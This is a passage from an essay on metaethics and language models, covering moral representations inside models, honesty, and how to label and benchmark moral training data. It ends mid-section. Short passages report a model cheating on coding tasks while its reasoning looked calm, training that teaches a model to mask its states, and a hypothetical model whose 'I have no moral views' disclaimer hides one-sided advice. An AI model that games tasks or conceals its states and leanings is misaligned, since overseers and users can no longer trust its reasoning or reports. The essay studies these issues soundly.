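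Lu thinks current language models are still like Deep Blue in ethics, because they generate moral judgments by predicting the next word and can't derive principles for themselves. In Lu's view, a model that refuses a harmful request is following a constraint its developers imposed, and a model that improves under reward training has learned to earn more reward without reconsidering its values.

The argument about prediction is weak. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that what a process rewards doesn't determine how a system comes to succeed. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet people came to track the truth on at least some subjects. A model might similarly work out moral principles because doing so helps it predict text or earn reward.

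Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, is much more impressed by current models, which he considers "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". His own experiments support him, and Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute more pessimistic research. But Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says he has mostly studied the ability. So a model could analyse the ethics of eating meat better than most people, as Lazar believes, and still have no intention of acting on its analysis, as Lu argues. Their real disagreement is over what counts as reasoning. Lu requires a model to derive its own principles, while Lazar asks whether its answer is well argued and falls within a socially acceptable range.

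Neither standard is a test of sincerity. A skilled debater can argue against eating meat better than most vegetarians and believe none of it. Lazar notes that current models can easily justify any side of a question, and he thinks they would deserve more trust if their judgments across many cases fitted together. Someone who took her moral views from her parents and never examined them would fail Lu's conditions, but she can still be sincere when she says that torture is wrong. A model that fails those conditions could also be sincere, if it has the right belief or attitude.

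### Moral judgments inside models

A model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, which it updates repeatedly before predicting the next word. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to moral concepts, then add or remove a pattern to see whether the model's answers change.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they collected about 200 short scenarios and found the pattern that distinguished them from other scenarios. They then tested whether the patterns picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concerns. The patterns did so for all five concerns in all seven models trained only to predict text, but the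 paper reports only that every score exceeded 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding a pattern while the model answered a moral questionnaire changed its answers roughly in proportion to the amount added. The models had acquired these patterns from ordinary text, and later training strengthened some and weakened others.

These patterns represent what a passage is about, such as betrayal or unfairness, but they needn't contain a verdict on it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied dilemmas in which two moral concerns conflict, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Simple classifiers, called probes, distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences using a small model's internal numbers, with 94.2% accuracy on average. Reblitz-Richardson concludes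 that the model represents the moral tension, "not a pre-resolved judgment". However, the probes learned to detect moral content rather than verdicts, so they could have missed a verdict.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested something closer to moral verdicts. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and had 14 models complete sentences ending in "is morally". They also wrote pairs about imprudence, rudeness, ugliness and bad evidence. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and 227 pairs passed this check.

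Liga and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. In each model they picked out ten heads that influenced moral answers. These heads were about as important for the other kinds of judgment. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the others, was 1.00, or 0.90 when the sentence didn't include "morally". Models apparently use the same components to judge a theft and a rude remark. On 400 scenarios from a standard test of moral judgment, removing the ten heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference in the models' answers between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

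An expressivist might welcome this result, since she thinks moral judgment draws on roughly this kind of general capacity for being for or against things. But a realist who believes in facts about prudence and good evidence as well as morality could also expect judgments about all three to share machinery. The result is mainly a reason for developers to be cautious about inferring a model's moral beliefs from its internal signals, since a signal that marks eating meat as bad might mean that it is bad for the heart. The models did distinguish these senses to some extent. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favored the human raters' category in 81% to 92% of cases. However, many of the internal features that had looked moral were mostly detecting the word "morally".

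### Why a decodable judgment is not yet a belief

*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes what a model knows from what we can learn by studying it. A researcher might learn from a model's internal numbers that most people condemn torture, but she could also learn this from a library, which has no beliefs. Belief also has a standard of correctness, which is truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

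- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where researchers know the answer and expect the model to know it.
- **Coherence:** it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same representation works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

For moral judgments, the criterion with the best evidence is use, because altering a model's internal patterns changes what it says. Accuracy is the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims such as "humans have free will", and "eating meat is wrong" would have to be excluded too. A developer can include the sentence about torture if she treats it as true, which an error theorist would refuse to do. Even then, the model might be representing what most people believe rather than what is true, since nearly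 everyone believes that torture is wrong. To tell the two apart, she would need moral questions on which she thinks most people are mistaken.

Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which moral claims are true, but coherence can be surprisingly hard to achieve. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of some belief probes fell from more than 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. A probe for moral belief would need to handle both "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is not wrong".

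Realism might give us more reason to expect a model to represent moral and non-moral truth uniformly. If moral beliefs are ordinary beliefs about a special kind of fact, a model would naturally mark "torture is wrong" as true in the same way as "Paris is in France". An expressivist has less reason to expect this, although a quasi-realist could point out that the two sentences behave alike in arguments. Yu, Reblitz-Richardson, Liga and their colleagues looked for moral and evaluative patterns but did not test whether a model's general representation of truth extends to moral sentences.

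### What might count as an attitude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) would serve expressivists better. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and extracted the pattern of the model's internal activity for each emotion. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

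Activities that activated the "hostile" pattern more strongly tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.74. Adding the pattern while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, an "angry" pattern also became active when a user wanted help increasing engagement among young, poorer customers who were spending heavily.

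This is at least something like disapproval, but it falls short in two ways. The patterns mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including a fictional character's, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state. An expressivist can answer that people don't feel disapproval continuously either, and that someone asleep still disapproves of fraud. More seriously, the test measured which activities the model would choose for itself. A person who merely dislikes fraud may not mind others committing it, but a person who thinks fraud is wrong is against that too.

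Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. Whether this matters depends on the version of expressivism. If disapproval has to be felt, the patterns may not amount to disapproval, but they come closer if disapproval is a plan to avoid and discourage something. Lazar raises a related question about sentimentalism, which bases moral judgment on emotion: a model that judged well without feeling anything might be a counterexample, but one that relied on equivalents of emotions might support the theory.

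### Whether honesty aims at truth

So far honesty has been a relation between what a speaker says and what is in her mind. Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, thinks that this leaves something out. He argues as follows:

1. An honest speaker necessarily intends to express the truth.
2. If acts of some kind necessarily have an aim, ideal acts of that kind achieve it.
3. So ideally honest acts express the truth.

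Suppose you mistakenly believe that Girish was playing the trumpet at 10pm, and you say so. On Dougherty's view, you were completely honest, because you were as honest as you could be, but not ideally honest. Dougherty rejects the objection that honest speakers aim only to express their beliefs, arguing that to believe something is to believe that it is true. Even "I believe that Frida is innocent" is meant to express a truth about what the speaker believes. He adds that we value honesty largely because we want to learn about the world, not just one another's minds.

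If Dougherty is right, a developer who trains for honesty can't avoid the dispute over moral truth. If error theory is correct, nobody could be ideally honest in saying that torture is wrong. Ayer's theory creates a different difficulty, because someone who condemns torture isn't trying to express a truth about it, yet she would surely be dishonest if she secretly approved. Dougherty could reply that she indirectly and falsely conveys that she disapproves. His second premise is more doubtful, because a critic can agree that a true statement is better than a false one without agreeing that it is more honest.

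The philosopher N.G. Laskowski argues that AI systems should be honest and not merely truthful. According to MINT's *Book Chapter*, he bases AI honesty on vindicating human expectations and replies in detail to objections from Evans and colleagues. He draws on Thomas Hurka's work on asymmetries between values, and on the ideal observer tradition, which explains right and wrong in terms of what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of.

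The appeal to expectations suits moral statements well. Suppose a model tells a user that keeping hens in cages is wrong and then, when she asks it to order groceries, buys eggs from caged hens without comment. Its statement may be true, but she reasonably expected it to affect what the model did next. Evaluators can test whether a model acts as its statements lead users to expect without deciding whether models have beliefs or attitudes. They would still have to decide which expectations the model should meet, since a user may also expect it to feel revulsion at the cages, and the honest response might then be to correct her.

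Laskowski and Nathan Robert Howard have also developed a general account of honesty as pursuing an activity by the rules one is entrusted to follow. They compare dishonesty to cheating at a game and say it doesn't have to involve lying (University of Maryland, *Nick in Political Philosophy*, 2026).

### A model that says it has no moral views

Suppose a developer trains a model to say "I have no moral views" whenever a user asks. She then tests its advice in 200 conversations. In 100 of them a meat-eater is thinking of becoming a vegetarian, and in the rest a vegetarian is thinking of eating meat again. The model encourages 90 of the meat-eaters to make the change, but only 15 of the vegetarians.

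This might reflect the model's beliefs about health or cost, so she repeats the test with users who say they don't care about either, and then with meat grown from cells without killing an animal. If the model still favors vegetarianism in the first case but not the second, concern for animals is probably influencing its advice.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests a model's honesty by comparing its statements with beliefs elicited from the model itself, and takes consistent answers to related questions as a sign of belief. By that standard, the model may well believe that eating meat is wrong. An expressivist would notice that it steers people away from meat, as someone who disapproved of eating it would. But the developer can't tell from either result whether the disclaimer is a lie, because that also depends on what the model believes about itself.

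| The model's state | Is "I have no moral views" honest? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a moral view and believes that it has one | No | No |
| It has a moral view but believes that it has none | Yes | No |
| It has no moral view and believes that it has none | Yes | Yes, but the advice is still one-sided |
| It has no beliefs or attitudes at all | No, or the question doesn't apply | Yes, if the output has a meaning |

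Training the model to repeat the disclaimer might produce the second state, a strategic delusion about the model itself instead of about meat. A truthfulness check could still catch it, because "I have no moral views" isn't a moral claim and even an error theorist can call it false.

In the third state, the disclaimer is honest and true, but a user who relies on it will assume the advice is neutral. This is wrong on Howard and Laskowski's account, because an adviser whom people trust to be impartial breaks the rules by favoring one side, even if it tells no lies. Even if people can't entrust a model with a rule, they can entrust its developer with one. A developer who has seen the test results is misleading users if she keeps the disclaimer and does nothing about the advice.

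A trainer shouldn't simply penalise a model for expressing moral views. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach it to mask them. In its experiments, strengthening a "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Penalising moral views could likewise teach a model to hide them, though these experiments didn't test that.

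If she doesn't want to change the advice, she could train the model to say, "My advice tends to favor eating less meat, partly because of the harm to animals." She can check this statement against the 200 conversations and the follow-up tests, whatever she thinks about moral facts or machine beliefs. She would have to repeat the tests after each round of training, because training could change the advice and make the statement false.

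## Choosing the right answers for moral training data

A developer who can't tell whether a model believes its moral statements still has to choose the answers the model learns from. In the imitation stage of training, someone pairs a question such as "Is eating meat wrong?" with an answer for the model to copy. Similar questions and answers, kept out of training, can later serve as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Both uses require someone to decide which answers count as correct.

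### Whether a moral benchmark needs moral facts

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a model's answers with a ground truth.
2. In ethics, the ground truth would have to consist of moral facts, and the people who build the benchmark would need some way of knowing them.
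3. If moral realism is false, there are no moral facts.
4. So if moral realism is false, no benchmark can measure how ethical a model is.

LaCroix and Luccioni object that researchers take moral realism for granted whenever they score a model's moral answers as correct or incorrect. In the 2025 version of their paper, they say that these researchers beg the question. They don't claim that realism is false.

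Many anti-realists would reject step 3. Constructivists and relativists think that some moral claims are true, so they can have an answer key once they settle whose standpoint counts. An error theorist who thinks that all claims of wrongness are false also has a complete key, but it is useless because a model could score 100% by answering "false" every time. The argument is strongest if Ayer is right that moral claims are neither true nor false.

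LaCroix and Luccioni mention Blackburn's quasi-realism as one alternative to objective ethics, but a quasi-realist can also label answers as correct or incorrect. She labels "torturing a child for fun is fine" as incorrect based on her own moral judgment, and she can still admit that some of her labels may be mistaken.

A quasi-realist who scores models against her own moral beliefs can still say that her benchmark measures whether they are right, not just whether they agree with her. A history teacher also marks essays by her own beliefs, yet she is marking whether the students are right about the past. The comparison is imperfect because the teacher can check her beliefs against documents, while the quasi-realist can only do more moral thinking. But a non-naturalist realist can't check her moral beliefs any other way either.

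The second half of step 2 is therefore the more serious demand in LaCroix and Luccioni's argument. Anyone who labels moral answers needs a reason to trust the labels, and realism doesn't provide one.

### Rare cases and declared values

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible whether or not there is a ground truth, so this argument would apply even if realism were true. An AI system can meet an unlimited variety of situations. Developers can easily collect examples of the common ones, but a system that enough people use will eventually face something its training data didn't cover. If that is a moral situation, the system may hurt somebody, which is more serious than a chess program losing a game because it met an unfamiliar position.

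This conclusion is too strong, because a moral benchmark could provide evidence about a model without guaranteeing its behavior. In the same way, a driving test covers very few of the situations a driver will meet, but it still gives examiners useful evidence about how well she drives.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether a model can apply what it learns to unfamiliar cases. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, tested this by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort situations by the moral concern at stake. For example, throwing a child out of his own birthday party belongs with hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother because both involve authority, although the descriptions share almost no words. BERT did much better on its training examples than on new situations. Increasing the number of examples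 from 1,000 to 210,000 brought little or no improvement on new situations, though it helped a great deal when the task was to tell positive from negative opinions.

Current models are far more capable than BERT, so this weakness may be less severe in them. Still, the result suggests that a developer should spend her budget on varied cases rather than on thousands of similar ones.

LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics. A developer would have to say which values her model aligns with, and in what context, instead of calling it ethical. They think this is an improvement because values are "unambiguously relative", so anyone who mentions them has to say whose they are.

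Some realists will dispute this because they think pain is bad whatever anybody values. The practical advice holds either way, since even an error theorist can accept the label "Eating meat conflicts with the value of sparing animals" as true. But if the model tells users simply that eating meat is wrong, they will hear an ordinary moral claim, which an error theorist considers false. Stating her values also doesn't help the developer choose them.

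### Labels from a crowd

Asking a lot of people is the obvious way to get labels without relying on one person's values. In the Moral Machine, an online game that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, players saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose whom it should spare, for example passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, humans or pets. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some of the researchers behind the game suggested that a dataset of around 500,000 responses could be used.

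A developer could score a model on how closely its choices in driving dilemmas match the average player's. LaCroix and Luccioni object that this would measure agreement with the players, and that what people say they would do doesn't determine what a car ought to do. They add that philosophers design such dilemmas to have no right answer, so as to bring out conflicts between moral theories. Car companies also have a stake in the outcome, since customers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers.

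A quasi-realist can agree with all of this, because she distinguishes what the players approve of from what she approves of. Only a relativist could treat the players' average choice as the moral truth, and only if she took their standards to be the relevant ones. The people who happened to play an online game are an odd community to choose as the source of moral standards.

ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, covers a much wider range of situations and takes its labels from paid crowdworkers. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, relabeled 100 random items from each of three categories. One category is meant to test utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible, by having a model pick the more pleasant of two scenarios. The two philosophers disagreed with the crowdworkers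 on 19% of these pairs and thought 17% needed more context. Among the items about duties, they found that 8% needed more context and 18% didn't test ethics, because a model could answer them by noticing that something was physically impossible.

Metaethics can't explain the 19%. It is hardly a moral question which of two scenarios is more pleasant, and a realist and an expressivist have no reason to answer it differently. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a much lower average labelling error, 3.3%, in some of the most widely used AI datasets, but the 19% is not necessarily all error, since the crowd could sometimes be right when it disagrees with the two philosophers.

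Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also doubt that the items test the theories they are named after. Any plausible moral theory addresses pleasure, rules and character. Theories differ in which they treat as fundamental, so a question about which scenario is more pleasant can't show which theory a model follows.

In 2021, Delphi's developers tried to build a model that makes moral judgments by training it on descriptions of situations paired with judgments about them. Liu and colleagues mention a criticism by Zeerak Talat and others that the developers wanted a model that judges what people ought to do but used a method that teaches it what people think. This is the same objection raised against the Moral Machine. It is correct, but what people think could still be good evidence of what they ought to do.

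### When a majority is good evidence

Suppose that 101 people label a yes-or-no moral question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. The result is about 98%. With only three labellers it would be 65%, and with eleven it would be 75%. So a large crowd of mediocre judges can be an excellent judge.

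If each labeller has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding labellers makes it wrong more often.

A developer can't tell from the votes which of these situations she is in. Suppose the labellers vote 61 to 40 that eating meat is fine. This split is equally likely whether eating meat is fine and each labeller is right 60% of the time, or eating meat is wrong and each labeller is right 40% of the time. If she considered these two possibilities equally likely before the vote, she should still do so afterwards. She needs a reason independent of the votes to think that people are better than chance at this sort of question, and Street's argument about evolution is meant to undermine such reasons for realists.

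Real labellers also share prejudices. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions but only a 20% chance on the rest, because of a shared prejudice. Each labeller is still right 60% of the time on average. But the majority is right on almost all of the first group and wrong on almost all of the second, so it is right only about 80% of the time, and hiring more labellers won't help.

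Realists, quasi-realists and constructivists who appeal to ideal reasoners all allow that an entire population can be wrong about a moral question, so for them a majority label is evidence that could mislead. Error theorists think a population is mistaken whenever it calls anything morally wrong. A cultural relativist can give the majority much more authority if the labellers come from the right culture and have thought about what their standards imply. For a subjectivist, every labeller in a 61 to 40 vote may be right, while for Ayer there is no moral fact that the labellers could get right or wrong.

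Voting has another defect, which matters on any of these theories. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, point out that combining people's judgments can produce an inconsistent set. Suppose three labellers answer three questions about meat:

| | Is it wrong to cause animals avoidable suffering? | Does eating meat cause animals avoidable suffering? | Is eating meat wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
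| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer who used all three majority labels would train her model to make a logical error.

### Rubrics written by philosophers

A developer could ask philosophers instead, but those who answered the PhilPapers survey were nearly evenly split over eating meat. Chiu, Lee and colleagues avoid this problem in *MoReBench* (2025) by asking experts what a good answer should consider rather than which conclusion it should reach. *MoReBench* contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In some, an AI system has to make the decision itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce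 medicine to sick children.

For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for marking answers, and another reviewed it. About two thirds of the experts had doctorates. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, each weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model judges which criteria an answer meets and adds up their weights to produce a score.

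Lazar puts the best models' scores at around 60% to 70%. When Zhu and Lazar rescored 13 models on the 500 public dilemmas, the scores ranged from 63% to 75%. Experts didn't do obviously better. Chiu, Lee and colleagues had experts write high-quality answers of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas, and these averaged 0.53 to 0.55, where a perfect answer scores 1. The comparison is rough, because longer answers have more opportunities to meet criteria and 30 dilemmas is a small sample.

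Those expert answers were part of a test for bias. One group of experts argued for a randomly chosen side of each dilemma, and another group argued for the other side. Their average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly, so the rubrics apparently don't favor either conclusion, which is what Chiu, Lee and colleagues wanted. But a realist who thinks one side of a dilemma is right, or a quasi-realist who has made up her mind, will notice that a well-argued mistake scores as well as a well-argued truth. Training on such rubrics could teach a model to argue carefully, but it wouldn't enforce a truthfulness rule on the model's conclusions.

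*MoReBench* also includes 150 examples in which experts reason strictly within one of five moral theories. Metaethics matters less here, since an error theorist can agree that Kant's theory forbids a certain lie. A developer could train a model to explain what each theory implies about eating meat, and leave open which theory is correct. On these examples, models scored about 65% on average when reasoning as a Kantian or a utilitarian, but 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics.

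Zhu and Lazar suspected that the main benchmark had underrated the models. The philosophers' rubrics listed everything a good answer might consider, but the models had written ordinary answers, and a sensible answer leaves out many of those considerations. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0%, GPT-5.4 covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%.

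The 89% shows that Claude thought of most of the considerations the philosophers did, not that it got 89% of moral questions right. That is impressive, but weak models did nearly as well. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2%, and the somewhat larger Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can list the relevant considerations about meat without being able to weigh them.

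Zhu and Lazar also criticized the philosophers' criteria, many of which required an answer to make a point in a particular way or combined several demands in one. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that were narrower than the benchmark's own instructions allowed, about 44% of the total, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The average score of the 13 models' ordinary answers then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. The original criteria may have been unfair, but the new ones may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0% on them, less than three points behind the best. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models whose scores rose.

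Zhu and Lazar suggest that models could write future rubrics under human supervision. This would be much cheaper than hiring philosophers, but it would change what the rubrics reward. Zhu and Lazar compared the criteria that only the models wrote with those that only the philosophers wrote. The models wrote 597 about framing the dilemma in a balanced way, while the philosophers wrote 103. The models also wrote 829 about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective, compared with the philosophers' 285. The philosophers paid more attention to particular consequences, such as effects on someone's career. A model trained on model-written rubrics might well hedge more about eating meat and say less about what happens to the animals.

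### Why matching verdicts is a poor test

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. About 75% of the papers compared models' judgments with reference answers, and only 15% considered whether the judgments were reasonable.

Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so the reference answer depends on whom researchers ask and how they combine the replies. A verdict also doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new situations. For example, a model might call eating meat wrong only because the question mentions a slaughterhouse, and then have nothing useful to say about fishing.

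Snoswell and colleagues also complain that researchers give models neat summaries containing all the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A model managing a farm's accounts, for example, would have to detect without such a summary that a cheaper feed was making the hens ill.

In place of matching verdicts, Snoswell and colleagues propose that evaluators ask whether a model is reasonable. They look for four things:

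- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
- It can give adequate reasons for them.
- It treats morally similar cases alike.
- When it makes mistakes, they are reasonable mistakes.

The idea comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that citizens of a free society who disagree deeply about morality can cooperate without settling who is right, as long as they deal with one another reasonably. Lazar says this approach doesn't require dilemmas to have objectively right answers. It doesn't rule them out either, so a realist can adopt the same standard by treating careful people's disagreement about meat as a sign that nobody has strong enough evidence to be sure.

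However, somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. Galatolo and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with AI advisers that apply whatever moral principles a user gives them. A user's principle might be to make other people suffer as much as possible, and a developer who excludes it is taking a moral stance. Snoswell and colleagues accept that extreme cases may have a ground truth, and the sentence about torturing a child is surely one of them. So evaluators who use the reasonableness standard must still treat some moral claims as true, though fewer than they would without it.

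If the acceptable range is whatever a society accepts, the standard faces the same objection about slavery that cultural relativism does. To avoid this, evaluators have to judge whether the reasons for a view are actually good, which means making moral judgments of their own, as a realist or quasi-realist would expect.

Models can also recite good reasons without following them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models, regardless of size, nearly always used the language of the highest stages in a well-known theory of moral development, and that some of them chose actions that didn't fit the reasons they gave. An evaluator who graded those reasons by their wording would have overrated the models. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a more demanding method, which asks a model critical questions about its argument and scores how well it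 responds in defense. The researchers used only ambiguous dilemmas because they thought clear-cut ones would make justification trivial.

Lazar himself doubts that being reasonable will be enough for much more powerful AI systems. His example is a strict libertarian whose morality amounts to selfish non-interference. That view may be reasonable, if unpleasant, in a neighbor, but few people would want a superintelligent system to hold it. One alternative is to build the system around a demanding conception of moral truth, which Lazar thinks should terrify anyone who doesn't share it. He would rather treat a superintelligent system as liberals treat the state, by limiting its power and requiring it to justify its actions to the people it affects in terms they can't reasonably reject. A realist who is less sure of her moral views than of realism might accept this too.

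### One question under four policies

Suppose a developer has three candidate answers to "Is eating meat wrong?":

- **A:** "Yes. Farm animals suffer, and most people can eat well without meat."
- **B:** "No. Their suffering matters, but careful farms cause little of it, and some people depend on meat."
- **C:** "No. Animals don't matter, so do what you like to them."

She could label them by majority vote, and in this example 61 of 101 labellers say that eating meat isn't wrong. She could use a rubric that gives 3 points for taking animals' suffering seriously, 2 for considering people who depend on meat, 2 for distinguishing between kinds of farm, and 3 for not endorsing cruelty. She could follow LaCroix and Luccioni and declare a value, such as never killing animals where people have other food. Or she could ask whether each answer is reasonable.

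| Policy | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Rubric | 6 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |
| Declared value | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Reasonableness | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The majority vote is the worst of these policies for training because it can't distinguish B from C. The rubric can, but it scores B above A only because B covers more, and a longer version of A could also score 10. The declared value gives clear labels, but their quality depends on how good the value is.

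The reasonableness test seems the most sensible for a question like this, but if the developer trains on both A and B, the model will learn to assert each of them some of the time. A realist will say that at least one of these verdicts is false, and a quasi-realist will agree, because she can't accept both. The model may also learn to tell vegans A and ranchers B.

These problems don't arise for a question about torturing a child for fun. With ordinary labellers and decent values, all four policies would reject an answer defending it, so the developer can train the model to condemn the torture. An error theorist would still object that the condemnation isn't true, but he could offer "nothing justifies it" instead. For the question about meat, the developer could rewrite A and B so that each admits the other may be right, but she would then have to decide how much doubt the model should express.

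## Rewarding moral reasoning without an answer key, and checking the result

Once a model can imitate chosen answers, a developer can use rewards to train it to give better ones. This works well in mathematics because a program can check every step of a formal proof. The developer doesn't need to know how to prove a statement, or even whether it is true. She lets the model attempt a proof and rewards it when the program accepts the proof.

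Nobody can write a program that checks whether eating meat is wrong, not even a moral realist who is sure that there is an answer. Developers therefore have to reward something they can measure, such as giving answers that fit together or arguing well, and hope that good moral judgment comes with it.

Lazar separates three ways a model's answers can fit together. A model is consistent if it answers the same question the same way every time. It is robust if its answer stays the same when the question changes in a way that makes no moral difference. It is coherent if its answers to morally different questions make sense together. For example, a coherent model that condemns keeping hens in cages also has something sensible to say about caging rabbits. Lazar cares most about coherence because models will face situations unlike any in their training, and nobody can predict from an incoherent model's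 past answers what it will do there.

### Whether moral truths fit together

Coherence is a good guide to the truth in geography. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, so a model that has learned one fact can infer the other. A false claim about Paris's location will also contradict many true ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome gaps and errors in their training data because truths form a "relatively simple web" and lies don't fit into it. Queloz compares such a model to a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. If she investigates long enough, the story will contradict something she knows.

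Queloz doubts that this works in ethics. He relies on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, whose view he divides into four claims:

1. There are many values, and they don't all reduce to one, such as happiness.
2. Some of them conflict by their nature, as truthfulness does with kindness and liberty with equality.
3. No common scale or general rule settles these conflicts.
4. So we shouldn't expect the truths about values to form a coherent system.

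The third claim doesn't imply that our choices are arbitrary. Someone can have good reasons to put kindness ahead of truthfulness in one case, but those reasons won't give her a rule for the next.

Suppose a woman has promised her dying grandmother to cook the family's traditional lamb, but also believes that she ought not to have an animal killed for a meal. Pluralists think that both of her beliefs may be true, whereas if two maps disagreed about Paris, one of them would be wrong. She has to decide which belief matters more, and she will regret not acting on the other, which may lead her to apologise or make amends. On this view, a developer who trained a model to drop one of the two beliefs would make it more coherent but less accurate. Queloz similarly criticises researchers who extracted moral requirements from a language model and then filtered out the inconsistent ones.

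This doesn't mean that a developer should tolerate contradictions. The woman's two beliefs produce one only with some help:

1. She ought to cook the lamb.
2. She ought to spare the lamb.
3. So she ought to do both.
4. She can't do both, and nobody ought to do what they can't.

Williams blocked the contradiction by rejecting the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3. A pluralist can therefore accept both of the woman's beliefs and still object if a model says that eating meat is wrong, all things considered, and also that it isn't. The developer can penalise the model for that, but she shouldn't penalise it for saying there are strong reasons on both sides.

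Realists can accept all of this. Queloz cites the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who stresses that values can be real without forming a system. A utilitarian anti-realist might expect moral claims to fit together much better than a pluralist realist would, because utilitarians recognise only one basic value.

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) reply to Queloz in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, blaming the way models are built. Nothing in the design of current models guarantees that a system that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". Eponon and colleagues think training on human feedback only patches this defect, much as Ptolemy's extra assumptions patched Earth-centred astronomy. They point to models that could solve competition maths problems but failed when two easy school problems were linked.

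Current models are far better at mathematics, so this kind of evidence is outdated. Even if the diagnosis is right, it doesn't answer Queloz, who asks how much coherence could help a model in principle. Even a perfectly designed model would go wrong if it forced conflicting values into a single system. Queloz and his critics could both be right, and better designs would then help more with geography than with ethics.

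### A tournament of moral arguments

A developer could reward good arguments instead, on the theory that models that argue well also judge well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on a small model, Gemma-4 4B, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*.

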